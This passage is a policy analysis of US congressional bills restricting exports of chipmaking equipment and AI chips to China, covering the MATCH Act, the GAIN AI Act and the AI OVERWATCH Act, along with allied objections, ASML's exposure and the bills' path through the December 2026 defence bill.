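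A president might even find the Act useful in negotiations with China. When Chinese negotiators ask for looser equipment controls, American officials could reply that only Congress can grant them. Treasury Secretary Bessent has thanked Congress for a law on investment in China, saying it helps to be able to tell the Chinese "I'm happy to refer things to the Hill".

ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing might also react less strongly to Congress than to Trump, and cites the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, which limited trade with the Soviet Union. The example fits the argument poorly, because Moscow responded within weeks by abandoning its trade agreement with Washington.

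### The allies' objections

The Dutch government's main objection is that the Netherlands should decide for itself what Dutch companies export to China, IO+ reported. Prime Minister Rob Jetten and the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the bill, and Sjoerdsma arranged talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December. Dutch MPs backed the government in November, and some called for European measures to protect companies such as ASML, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes.

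The European Commission took the same position. Shortly before the December text came out, Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on one another.

Japan has at least as much at stake but has campaigned less visibly. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon all make equipment that the Act could affect. Tokyo Electron relied on China for a larger share of its 2024 revenue than ASML did, and its field engineers also work in Chinese factories. The Japanese government may prefer to negotiate in private or let the Dutch make the case, so its lack of public opposition does not mean it would accept the deadline.

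ASML has called the bill a bad idea and argues that cutting China off would speed up Chinese toolmaking. It publicly opposed the Act again on 9 December, warning of knock-on effects for the whole chip industry, according to Boero (2026), in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*. The warning has some basis, because Chinese factories also use immersion machines to make older chips for the rest of the world, and customers elsewhere would be affected if those factories could not repair their machines. The committee text limits this risk by excluding many of the older factories from its servicing rules, although the countrywide controls would still require a licence to service the listed machines there.

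Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. That looks like an upper limit. If China accounts for a fifth of ASML's revenue, $9 billion would be all of its sales there in a year when it takes in $45 billion worldwide. ASML could still supply foreign-owned factories in China, and perhaps sell simpler machines to Chinese factories that make older chips. It could also sell some of its immersion machines elsewhere. Servicing income would be harder to replace, because the machines ASML would have to stop repairing are already in China.

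Beijing's objection is broader. In July Liu Chang, the Chinese embassy's spokesman in Washington, said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). He made no specific threat. But the truce over rare earths runs only until 10 January 2027, so if the Act became law in December, China could respond within weeks by letting the truce lapse. It could also punish companies that obey the American rules. ASML would then have to break one government's law or provoke the other.

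### Does a deadline bring allies in or drive them away?

Supporters of the Act expect the deadline to produce an agreement, because allied governments would rather write their own rules than have Washington write them. The closest precedent is the Dutch takeover of licensing for the NXT:1970i and 1980i, eleven months after the United States had claimed authority over some sales of both models. The Dutch rule did not achieve the result Washington wanted, because factories that officially made older chips could still buy the machines.

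The main precedent on the other side is from 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop the Soviet Union from building a gas pipeline to Western Europe. With little consultation, he ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on it. European governments ordered the companies to resume, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

ChinaTalk points out that the cases differ. Western Europe wanted the gas for its own security, whereas the Dutch and Japanese mostly stand to lose sales. Washington has also been negotiating with both governments for years, and they have let it use the foreign direct product rule to stop banned tools from reaching China through other countries. ChinaTalk adds that the allies have put up with worse, including American threats to annex Greenland. But a government that has already accepted several affronts may be less willing to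 accept another.

The other fear is that toolmakers would respond by removing American parts. The MATCH Act's threshold of zero would give them less reason to do so than the usual de minimis rule, which lets a company escape American authority by using somewhat fewer American parts. Under the Act, a company would have to remove every controlled American part and then find chips made without American tools, and BIS already tells exporters to presume that no such chips exist.

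The incentive is stronger if BIS restricts the supply of components, as the December text seems to intend. American suppliers would then refuse to sell parts for machines bound for China, while a toolmaker with a Japanese or European supplier could keep shipping. The United States might still claim authority over the machine, but if the toolmaker's government told it to ignore the claim, Washington would have lost its most direct way to enforce it.

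ASML could not make that change quickly, because it owns Cymer and has built its machines around suppliers that took decades to develop. Japanese toolmakers could make it more easily, because Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of equipment parts. The Act could therefore backfire most in etching and deposition, where Tokyo Electron competes directly with American companies and Chinese tools are already nearly good enough for advanced chips.

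On this evidence, a deadline would probably produce new Dutch and Japanese rules, but weaker ones than the sponsors want. The April texts would let officials accept any allied controls with "the same practical effect" as American ones, and an administration trying to preserve its truce with China would have reason to apply that standard loosely. Replacing American parts would take longer than the five years the Act would last, at least in lithography. But companies and governments that expected Congress to renew the Act would have to start well before it expired, and their first investments would be hard to distinguish from ordinary efforts to find a second supplier.

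## Congress and chip sales: from the GAIN AI Act to the defence bill of December 2026

The AI OVERWATCH Act, the third chip bill in the defence bill, covers chips rather than the chipmaking machines that the MATCH Act covers. It would temporarily ban sales of the best chips to China and let Congress review sales of the rest, which BIS now licenses without asking anyone outside the executive branch. Its sponsors introduced it after an earlier attempt to restrict Nvidia's sales failed in December 2025.

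### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, led that earlier attempt, the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act. It would have made chipmakers offer AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other adversaries. The Act would not have banned any chip outright. It would have had little effect when chips were plentiful, but in a shortage it could have stopped most sales to China. Nvidia had good reason to worry, because it has struggled to make enough chips for its American customers.

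The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the 2025 defence bill. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign to remove it, with White House backing, according to The Business Times. Congressional leaders published the final text without the Act on Sunday 7 December 2025. The next day President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The defence bill passed by 312 to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate, and Trump signed it on 18 December, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

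Five weeks after Congress dropped the Act, BIS put a similar condition into its H200 rule, which requires exporters to show that sales to China will not delay American orders. The administration evidently could accept the principle that American customers come first. But BIS can rewrite the rule whenever it likes, which it could not have done with the Act.

Sponsors of AI bills keep returning to the defence bill because few other routes work. Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through that bill. But a few congressional leaders negotiate the final text, and members then vote on the whole package. Opponents can therefore defeat a measure by persuading those leaders, as Nvidia did in 2025, without winning a public vote.

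### Three versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and six other Republicans introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) on the day Trump signed that defence bill. The six included the chairmen of the Intelligence Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP, so senior members of Trump's own party were challenging a policy he had announced ten days earlier.

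Banks introduced the Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren. In June Mast offered the House a third version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the defence bill.

| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Mast's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips banned outright | None | Blackwell and better, and most new chips | Same as the Senate bill |
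| Notice to Congress before a licence | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| Resolution to block a sale | Yes, with a fast procedure | None | Yes, with no fast procedure |
| Existing licences for China | Ended | Ended | Ended |
| BIS may change the chip limits | 18 months after a required strategy | 24 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy |

The bill thus began as a way for Congress to review sales and became mainly a ban on the best chips.

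### Covered and restricted chips

The April and June texts use the same two categories. A "covered" chip needs a licence and a notice to Congress. The category includes chips that BIS already controls under 3A090, close equivalents, and any data-centre chip that reaches one of these limits:

- total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800;
- TPP of 2,400 with a performance density of 1.6;
- TPP of 1,600 with a performance density of 3.2;
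- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, link bandwidth of 1,100, or 1,700 for the two together.

The limits on computing power come from the October 2023 rule. The bandwidth limits are the unpublished ones reported after the H20 ban in April 2025, and the Act would write them into law.

A "restricted" chip is a covered chip that BIS may not license for China at all. It meets at least one of these conditions:

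- TPP of 21,000 or more;
- TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 21 or more;
- a first marketing date after 1 January 2026, and computing power that reaches any of the first three limits for covered chips.

The figure of 21,000 matches BIS's H200 rule. The density limit of 21 falls between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations. An H200 has a density of about 19.4 (15,824 ÷ 814). Half of a B200 would have a TPP of 18,000, which is under 21,000, but its density would be 22.5, given about 800 square millimetres of silicon.

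| Chip | TPP | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,370 | Covered, because of its memory |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | Covered |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | Restricted |
| A copy of the A100 first marketed in 2027 | 4,992 | Restricted |

Under the last row, Nvidia could get a licence for an H200 but not for a new chip with a third of its computing power. The date is there to stop companies from designing chips for the Chinese market, as Nvidia did with the A800, H800 and H20. However, BIS could still license a new chip with slightly less computing power than the H20 and much faster memory, because it would be covered but not restricted. Such a chip would be good at running finished models, as the H20 was.

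The rules apply to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it wants to use the chips, so ByteDance could not avoid them by building in Malaysia. They also apply to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State could add other countries that are under an American arms embargo.

### What officials would have to certify

Before BIS approved a licence for a covered chip, it would have to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the application and the proposed licence, with the number of chips, the buyer and any conditions. The longer notice in summer runs from 10 July to 7 September, when members are mostly away. BIS would also have to certify four things:

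- enforceable safeguards ensure that the buyer has not supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking, even indirectly, and will not do so;
- the sale will not harm the American defence industry, including the supply of chips and high-bandwidth memory to American customers;
- it will not harm America's technological leadership or its advantage in installed computing power;
- it will not harm national security.

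The condition on computing power, read literally, rules out almost every sale. The United States has about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 and China about 10 percent. Out of 20 million H100-equivalents, that is 14.4 million against 2 million, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. Selling China another 100,000 would cut the ratio to 6.9 to 1. Officials who wanted to approve the sale would have to argue that such a small change does not count, or that the revenue strengthens American companies.

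The condition on Chinese buyers is just as demanding. Officials would have to explain how the licence dealt with China's military-civil fusion policy and the laws that require companies to help the security services. Large Chinese technology companies work with the government in many ways, and nobody can certify what a company will do in future.

But the texts provide no way to challenge a certificate. An administration determined to sell could sign all four certificates and accept the criticism. The Director of National Intelligence could add a separate assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI, which might embarrass officials who had signed too readily.

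The supply condition comes from the GAIN AI Act. Mast's first version required enough memory and other major components to meet all American demand. The later versions require only that the sale not harm the supply.

### Why a blocking resolution would rarely block anything

Mast's first bill borrowed from the way Congress reviews arms sales. The President notifies Congress of a large sale, usually 30 days in advance, and Congress can pass a joint resolution to stop it. The President can veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. In 1986 the Senate fell one vote short of overriding President Reagan's veto of a resolution against missiles for Saudi Arabia. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

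A president who has just approved a sale of H200s would almost certainly veto a resolution against it, so such resolutions are useful mainly because they make members vote in public. The first House bill made such a vote likely. It used a 1976 procedure that lets senators force a resolution out of committee and limits debate, so opponents cannot filibuster. It also gave these resolutions priority in the House.

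Mast's June amendment dropped both provisions. Senate leaders could then let the 30 days run out without scheduling a vote, and a filibuster would raise the number of votes needed to 60. The Senate bill does not mention a resolution, but this makes little practical difference because Congress can pass a law against a sale whether or not an earlier law provides for it.

The notice itself may matter more. With arms sales, the State Department has customarily told the leaders of the relevant committees about a sale early, and has often held it back when one of them objected. A committee chairman who learned that BIS was about to license 100,000 chips for ByteDance could apply similar pressure, for example by delaying a nomination or a bill that the Commerce Department wanted. Congress now gets a yearly licensing report, which does not help it stop a particular sale.

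### A pause with no deadline

All three versions would cancel every existing licence to sell covered chips to Chinese companies on the day the Act became law. BIS would then have to refuse new applications until 14 days after the Commerce Secretary sent Congress a strategy on AI and China. In the April and June texts, the strategy is called the "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", and BIS would have one business day to refuse each application.

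None of the versions sets a deadline for the strategy, so an administration could keep the ban indefinitely by not writing one. An administration that wanted to sell H200s could write it quickly. Sales could then resume about six weeks later, after two weeks for the ban to lift and at least 30 days for Congress to review the first new licence.

The strategy would have to determine whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips, and estimate what Chinese AI could do with only Chinese chips made on Chinese machines. Supporters and opponents of the controls disagree on both questions. Mast's first bill would have had the Director of National Intelligence assess Chinese chip production. The later versions would have the Commerce Secretary, whose department licenses the sales, lead this work with other departments and the Director.

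### An easier route for American cloud companies

The Act would also loosen one part of the controls. Companies that BIS designated as "trusted United States persons" could send covered chips to most of the world without a licence, as long as they or their subsidiaries kept ownership and control of the chips. Microsoft could use this exemption to equip its own data centre in the United Arab Emirates, but Nvidia could not use it to sell chips to an Emirati company. The exemption would not cover Hong Kong, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo.

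A trusted company would have to keep at least half its computing power in the United States and have no more than 10 percent Chinese or other adversary ownership. It would also have to vet its customers, secure its data centres and submit to yearly checks. BIS would have 90 days to write the rules. The programme resembles the one for trusted operators in the abandoned AI Diffusion rule, but drops that rule's cap on how much computing power a company could put in any one country. It gives large cloud companies a reason to support a bill that chipmakers dislike.

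### Two years or 18 months

The April and June texts set no end date for the ban on restricted chips, but BIS could change the definition of those chips 24 months after submitting the strategy. The ban would therefore effectively last at least two years. To raise the limits, BIS would have to find that the change would not harm national security, consult the two committees, update the strategy and win a majority vote of the departments involved in licensing. State, Defense and Energy could together outvote Commerce, though all four departments answer to the President.

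Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the final text of December 2026 would ban Blackwell exports for the next 18 months. The Business Times reports a ban of at least 18 months. That wording would fit a ban that continues until BIS changes the limits, as in the earlier texts. Mast's first bill also let BIS act after 18 months, so negotiators may have gone back to that figure.

The six-month difference could determine which president makes the decision. If the Act becomes law at the end of December 2026 and the 18 months start at once, they end in late June 2028, nearly seven months before Trump leaves office. A 24-month wait would last until late December 2028 even if Commerce submitted the strategy on the first day, and a delay of more than a few weeks in submitting it would leave the decision to the next president.

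The ban would change little at first, because BIS already presumes that it will refuse licences to export Blackwell chips to China. But the ban would stop the President from making exceptions, which the current presumption allows.

Early reports on the final text do not say what it does to H200 sales. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the bill would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, which suggests that some form of review survived. If the final text follows the June version, the H200 would stay legal to sell, but Nvidia would lose its current licences and have to wait for the strategy and then for Congress. That would cost Nvidia little for now, since it stopped shipping Hopper chips to China in November.

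### The bills' course through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, the Chip Security Act in March and the MATCH Act in April. The large majorities for the last two showed that both parties supported them months before the Megaspeed scandal.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill on 16 June, but Senate Democrats blocked it in mid-July in protest at Trump's war in Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Most Democrats voted no. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that a vote for defence spending meant "de facto supporting this war".

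House Republicans had also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification requirements, before the bill went to the Senate. Trump had said he would sign nothing else until Congress sent him that measure. The narrow House vote therefore does not show what members thought about chips, and many Democrats who favoured export controls voted against the bill.

Negotiators worked from the House bill and the Senate committee's version, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Tim Scott also had to consent to the chip bills because his Banking Committee has jurisdiction over export controls. He consented on 3 December, the day Jensen Huang testified, and the leaders published the text on 8 December.

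The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) covers defence policy but also includes a water resources act, a forestry act, aviation safety measures and a ban on Chinese vehicles until at least 2042. Shepardson and Freifeld put its length at more than 4,000 pages. The House planned a separate vote on the vehicle ban for 9 December and could take up the whole bill the same week. The Business Times reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the chip controls within days. If Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

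### Who changed position

Many Republicans had wanted tighter controls all along, and the H200 announcement gave them a specific decision to oppose. Democrats also had long-standing security concerns, and the deal let them accuse Trump of selling national security for a 25 percent cut. The coalition became broad enough that Warren and the conservative Republican Tom Cotton, who agree on little else, both co-sponsored Banks's bill.

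The biggest change since 2025 was that Nvidia became less able to resist the bills. Reports of Huang's affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and his testimony about chips possibly diverted to China, made him a poor advocate for looser rules. Shepardson and Freifeld and The Business Times credit the scandal with giving the bills momentum. Committee votes had already shown support for them, but the scandal made helping Nvidia embarrassing just as a few leaders were deciding what to keep.

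Nvidia also had less to defend, because it had stopped selling AI chips to China and was forecasting no revenue from them. In December 2025 it had been about to gain the Chinese market for its H200 chips. The company still had a reason to oppose the bills, since a statute would make it harder to return to China under a friendlier policy. Opponents were still arguing against the bills in November. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Todd Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, urged members to leave the chip measures out so as not to harm the American chip industry.

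The White House's position is the least clear. It helped remove the GAIN AI Act in 2025, but early reports on the December text mention no similar effort. Its officials had tightened the rules on rented computing power in November, so they may have objected less to new controls than a year earlier. Trump could still veto the defence bill, but that would also block the year's military policy. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over other issues, and Congress overrode him.

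### Law or agency rules

The case for putting chip controls into law rests largely on the reversals over the H20 and the H200. Companies and allies cannot plan around rules that change so quickly. Allies might also reasonably ask why they should stop their toolmakers from selling to China if Washington may let its own chipmakers resume sales there.

How much the Act would stabilize policy depends on its details. An 18-month ban is shorter than the time between the first chip rule in October 2022 and the H20 ban in April 2025. The certifications would constrain a reluctant administration less than a cautious one. Because Commerce would decide when to submit the strategy, the executive branch would still control when H200 sales could resume.

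Supporters also expect more public scrutiny than BIS's rules get, since committees debate bills and the texts are public. But the final version came out of private negotiations, in a bill of thousands of pages that members might have to vote on within days. Anyone who had read the April and June texts would have to check the new one for changes. Congress would see more about sales, but the public might not, because the June amendment allows a resolution blocking a licence to disclose only the chips and the buyer.

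Agencies can act faster than Congress. Between Mast's first bill and the December text, BIS opened the Chinese market to the H200, and Nvidia sold into it and then left. BIS took 18 months to replace part of the AI Diffusion rule, but it can act within days when the White House wants it to.

How quickly officials can change the limits matters because the limits will become outdated. Huawei has moved the release of its Ascend 960DT, which should roughly match the H200's computing power, from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year. If Huawei can make enough of these chips, officials might want to let Nvidia compete with something better, but the Act would prevent that until at least mid-2028. Those who want China to have as little computing power as possible would see no problem with that. The Act also delays BIS's power to tighten the Act's definitions, although BIS could still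 restrict more chips under its ordinary powers.

The remaining argument is over whether the president should be free to use chip sales in bargaining with China. A president bound by statute could not have offered the H20 in the 2025 talks over rare-earth magnets, but China would also have had less to gain by restricting magnet exports. A statutory ban on Blackwell sales would weaken China's incentive to use such restrictions to obtain those chips, but it would also remove a concession that might be useful in an emergency.

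The trade could come up very soon, because the truce with China expires on 10 January 2027. If the defence bill becomes law before then, American negotiators will be unable to offer Blackwell chips in the talks, but the H200, chipmaking software and the 50 percent rule may still be negotiable.
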